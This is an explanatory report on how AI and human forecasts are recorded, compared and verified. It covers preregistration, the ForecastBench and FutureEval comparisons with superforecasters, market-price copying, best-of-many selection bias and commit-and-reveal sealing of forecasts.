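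Plans do not remove all of a researcher's freedom, because researchers can write or change them late. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers registered their trial before any participant began laboratory work. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had started but before they learned which group each result belonged to. Readers can see both dates and judge how much protection the plan provides. By comparison, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* acknowledges that some of the economists may have revised their plans after learning something about their results.

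A registered plan commits researchers to a method of measuring an effect, but it doesn't require them to predict the effect's size. METR's developer trial would have been less informative if METR had registered only an analysis plan.

van Miltenburg and colleagues favoured registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the results exist. If they accept it, the journal publishes the study whatever it finds. This removes the penalty for a failed hypothesis but takes time, and van Miltenburg and colleagues presented the format as a basis for "slow science". In AI research, slowness has a cost. The developers in METR's first trial used the leading tools of February to June 2025, and METR published the results in July. If reviewers had needed six months to approve the plan, the tools would have been out of date before the trial began.

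Machine-learning conferences have tried preregistration on a small scale. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) lists workshops on it at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2020 and 2021. The organisers called preregistration "an alternative publication model for machine learning research". Researchers can test the model at a workshop, but a workshop paper brings them less prestige than a paper at the main conference.

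### Which obstacles also affect AI forecasts

Much machine-learning research is exploratory. Researchers trying to improve a model may change their plan every day in response to the latest run, so a preregistered plan would soon be useless. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by exploring first, then committing to their formulas before testing them on later models. Forecasters of AI progress have even less reason to object to preregistration, because they are not designing an experiment. They can register a 40% chance today and a 60% chance next month, as long as both forecasts stay on record with their dates.

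Conference deadlines are also a weak excuse for not recording predictions. A paper that predicts benchmark scores for 2028 can appear on time with its predictions and resolution criteria in an appendix. Someone has to look up the outcomes and calculate the scores later, but by then the authors may have changed jobs, and a conference that wants new results has little use for a two-page update. Ruan and colleagues reduced the risk that their predictions would go unscored by committing to a date only four months away and adding the results to the same paper.

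Competition to publish first gives researchers a reason to hide their plans, since a rival who reads a registered hypothesis may test it sooner. They can avoid this by registering privately and releasing the dated record with the paper. Most AI forecasters don't need this secrecy because they predict public events, but AI companies might. A company that announces the expected score of its next model tells competitors how good the model is likely to be, and perhaps how much computing power it is using. OpenAI gave competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's training details, while Marin could announce its prediction before the run because it publishes everything. A company could deposit a sealed forecast with an outside auditor and release it with the model.

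The lack of reward for failed predictions affects forecasters most. A machine-learning researcher whose hypothesis fails may at least have a useful dataset or program to publish, but a commentator whose forecast fails has nothing else to show. Registered reports help researchers because a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the answer, and no conference or newspaper makes a similar commitment to forecasters. METR's trial avoided this problem by collecting forecasts from other people. The experts' errors made the paper more interesting and did not count against METR. If OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 had failed, the company would have had to decide whether to publish its own mistake, and nobody outside would have known about the mistake unless it did.

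## Companies that build forecasting software and seek public scores

Some start-ups volunteer for public scoring because a good score helps them find customers. FutureSearch, Preseen, Mantic and similar firms sell forecasts made by software, which usually combines language models with tools for searching the news. Their programs forecast elections, oil prices and interest rates in addition to developments in AI.

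One of Preseen's founders says hedge funds are the quickest buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation and has worked for the British government. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. The companies that turned down Robin Hanson's prediction markets apparently had little use for accuracy, but a hedge fund loses money on a bad forecast. A new firm with no reputation can show hedge funds its rank on an independent leaderboard.

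### Recording forecasts before the outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives programs 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two kinds of question. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from databases, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. The rest are "market questions", taken from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Firms download the questions and upload their forecasts, and the organisers update the scores every night as answers come in. They accept no forecasts on questions that have already resolved. A new program can appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because scores from a shorter period are unreliable.

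Metaculus runs a similar benchmark, FutureEval, with $175,000 a year in prizes. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 programs forecast on 297 questions, each open for 90 minutes. Metaculus also gave 99 of the questions to ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts so the programs couldn't copy them.

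Firms can test a program much faster on past events than on future ones, for example by asking it to forecast last year's election as if the vote were still a week away. But the result may be in the language model's training data, and the model may use it even when instructed not to. A search may also reveal the result by returning an article that carries an old date but contains later corrections.

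A firm can also run many versions of its program on the same past questions and keep one that scored well by luck. Neither problem can affect a forecast that a firm uploads before anyone knows the answer.

### The finding of parity in July 2026

In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, and superforecasters did better, at 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On a podcast, the statistician Nate Silver had expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two.

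On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of the leading program, from the firm Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's program was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

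If this is parity, it arrived four months before the predicted date and well inside the interval. But a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the human data are limited. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). The programs on the leaderboard answered later questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

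### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its reply eight days later, *Not So Fast*, objected that the Institute was comparing programs that keep improving with human performance from two years earlier.

Good Judgment had made other complaints in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, and they didn't work in teams. About eight people answered each question, whereas even a small contract with the company typically involves at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. Developers now know which databases the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. Some of the market questions are similar, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new situations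 with little data.

These are good reasons to think the benchmark understates what a team of superforecasters can do, but they don't show by how much. Good Judgment says language models haven't matched its forecasters in its client work, though it concedes the sample is small. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expected this only to "reset the clock" and proposed an ongoing contest with questions from real decision-makers and forecasts on an open dashboard.

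### Programs that copy the market price

Good Judgment's most specific objection was that a program can do well on ForecastBench's main leaderboard by copying. For each market question, programs can see the probability from a prediction market or forecasting site ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those probabilities, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. The company complained that the July announcement didn't mention the problem.

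The benchmark's makers discovered the copying and published these figures themselves. They also kept a second leaderboard for models that aren't given the prices. This only partly solves the problem, because the claim of parity is based on the main leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues noted that a program that can search the web could find the prices on its own.

Dominus calculated what a program would score on ForecastBench's market questions if it simply submitted the market price it had seen. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of these questions by the market's squared error, which it subtracts from the forecaster's. It then converts the result to an index on which higher is better. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's program, so copying alone can't explain the program's result. The superforecasters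 had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for making 527 comparisons.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster with the market on past decisions about US interest rates. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its explanations listed market prices among its main sources. The newspaper tried to keep information about the outcomes from leaking to the AI. Any remaining leaks would have helped the AI, so they can't explain why it didn't beat the market.

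### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

On 5 September 2026, a program won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Programs also came second and fifth in the four-month contest, which had hundreds of entrants. Metaculus users had given a program a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten, so their forecast had a Brier score of 0.72.

The winner was an individual, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who built his program in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four firms that had raised more than $15 million between them. Preseen had come third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. A forecaster who works with Preseen described such placings in the newsletter Telling the Future as "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons. The Cup has only about fifty questions, and the best human forecasters don't necessarily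 enter.

FutureEval's comparison with professionals is stricter. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten leading programs, does the same for the ten professionals, and gives the programs a score of

100 × ln(programs' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the programs typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

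| Season | Programs' average score | Probability given to the outcome, relative to the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, points out that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. Wilson's figures, published in December, are compatible with "equal" but don't support "beat".

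Metaculus has a stake in both sides of this contest because it sells the services of its professional forecasters and now offers an AI forecasting tool, Autocast. Hanania demonstrated Autocast with a Metaculus director in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. The Forecasting Research Institute has a less direct stake, but its benchmark becomes more important when firms compete on it and the press reports the results.

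### The best of twenty entries

A firm that enters several programs can advertise whichever does best. Three Torchcast entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, and Preseen had two of the top five in the spring FutureEval tournament. ForecastBench also accepts anonymous entries, so a firm could wait for a good result before attaching its name. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected that, with enough attempts, one program would pass the human benchmark by chance.

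Luck can make the best entry look impressive. Suppose a firm enters twenty programs that are exactly as accurate as the market. On every question the true chance is 50%, and a program and the market err by the same amount in opposite directions, one saying 42.5% and the other 57.5%. Whichever is on the right side gains 0.15 in squared error on the other, so each question amounts to a coin toss. Over 100 questions, the standard error of a program's average lead is

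0.15 / √100 = 0.015

The best of twenty independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the firm can expect its best program to appear 0.028 better than the market, although none of the twenty has any advantage. That is more than the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. A customer who believed the firm had entered only one program would put the chance of a result this good at about 3%.

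The effect is smaller if the programs make similar forecasts, as programs from one firm probably do. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the best would appear 0.020 better. Longer tests also reduce the effect. Over 350 questions, the best of twenty independent programs would appear 0.015 better.

Metaculus avoids this bias by choosing the ten best programs on questions that the professionals don't answer, then comparing them with the professionals on other questions, where earlier luck doesn't help. A firm could do something similar by naming its main entry before a season starts. Dominus considers it fair to test Cassi's program without correcting for the other 526, because the Institute had already singled it out. But the Institute chose it based on the same leaderboard, so luck may have helped it get selected.

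Trading profits are even easier to report selectively, since nobody has to mention the accounts that lost money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If a million people each started with $35 and kept betting everything on fair coin tosses, about 15 would win 16 times in a row and have $2.3 million. Such a return is much less likely to be luck if a program made it through hundreds of separate bets, but the total alone doesn't show how many bets there were.

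Profit also depends on when traders bet and how much. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a 57-day trial in which six AI models traded real money. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while their losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%.

### Sealing a forecast and opening it later

Foresight Arena is a contest for AI forecasters that uses a method called commit-and-reveal, so they don't have to trust the organiser's records. The paper, written by employees of Devnull, a company in Dubai, argues that nobody can sell a forecasting program without a record that customers can verify.

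1. The contest selects about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and sets a deadline.
2. A program chooses its probabilities and generates a long random number, which it keeps secret.
3. It puts the probabilities, the secret number and the number of the round through a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing a forecast from 62% to 63% produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the forecast.
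4. Before the deadline, the program publishes the fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger whose entries are very hard to alter.
5. After the deadline, it publishes the probabilities and the secret number. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the fingerprints match.
6. When Polymarket settles the questions, software on the blockchain calculates the Brier scores.

The secret number keeps rivals from finding a forecast by trial and error. Foresight Arena accepts probabilities in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so a forecast on a single question has only 10,001 possible values. Without the secret number, a rival could quickly calculate the fingerprint of each value and see which one matched.

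A matching fingerprint proves that the forecast existed before the deadline and that nobody has changed it since. Rivals could not have copied it before the deadline unless someone leaked it. An AI company afraid of informing competitors could register the expected score of its next model the same way, without an outside auditor.

Sealing a forecast doesn't settle what the question means. If a company sealed a 70% forecast that it would have "an automated researcher" by March 2028, the fingerprint would show whether the number had changed, but people could still disagree about what counts as an automated researcher. Foresight Arena uses Polymarket's answers, so it inherits any mistakes or disputed rulings there.

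A fingerprint also cannot show which forecasts are missing. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's claim that records on their system cannot be "selectively reported" is true only of a single account. Anyone can register, so a firm could open twenty accounts under different names and advertise only one. Outside such a contest, a forecaster could likewise publish twenty fingerprints and reveal only the forecast that came true. To prevent this, forecasters would have to identify all their accounts in advance and promise to reveal every forecast by a fixed date, and readers would have to count any unrevealed forecast as a failure. Even then, readers could not detect a forecast that somebody made privately and never fingerprinted.
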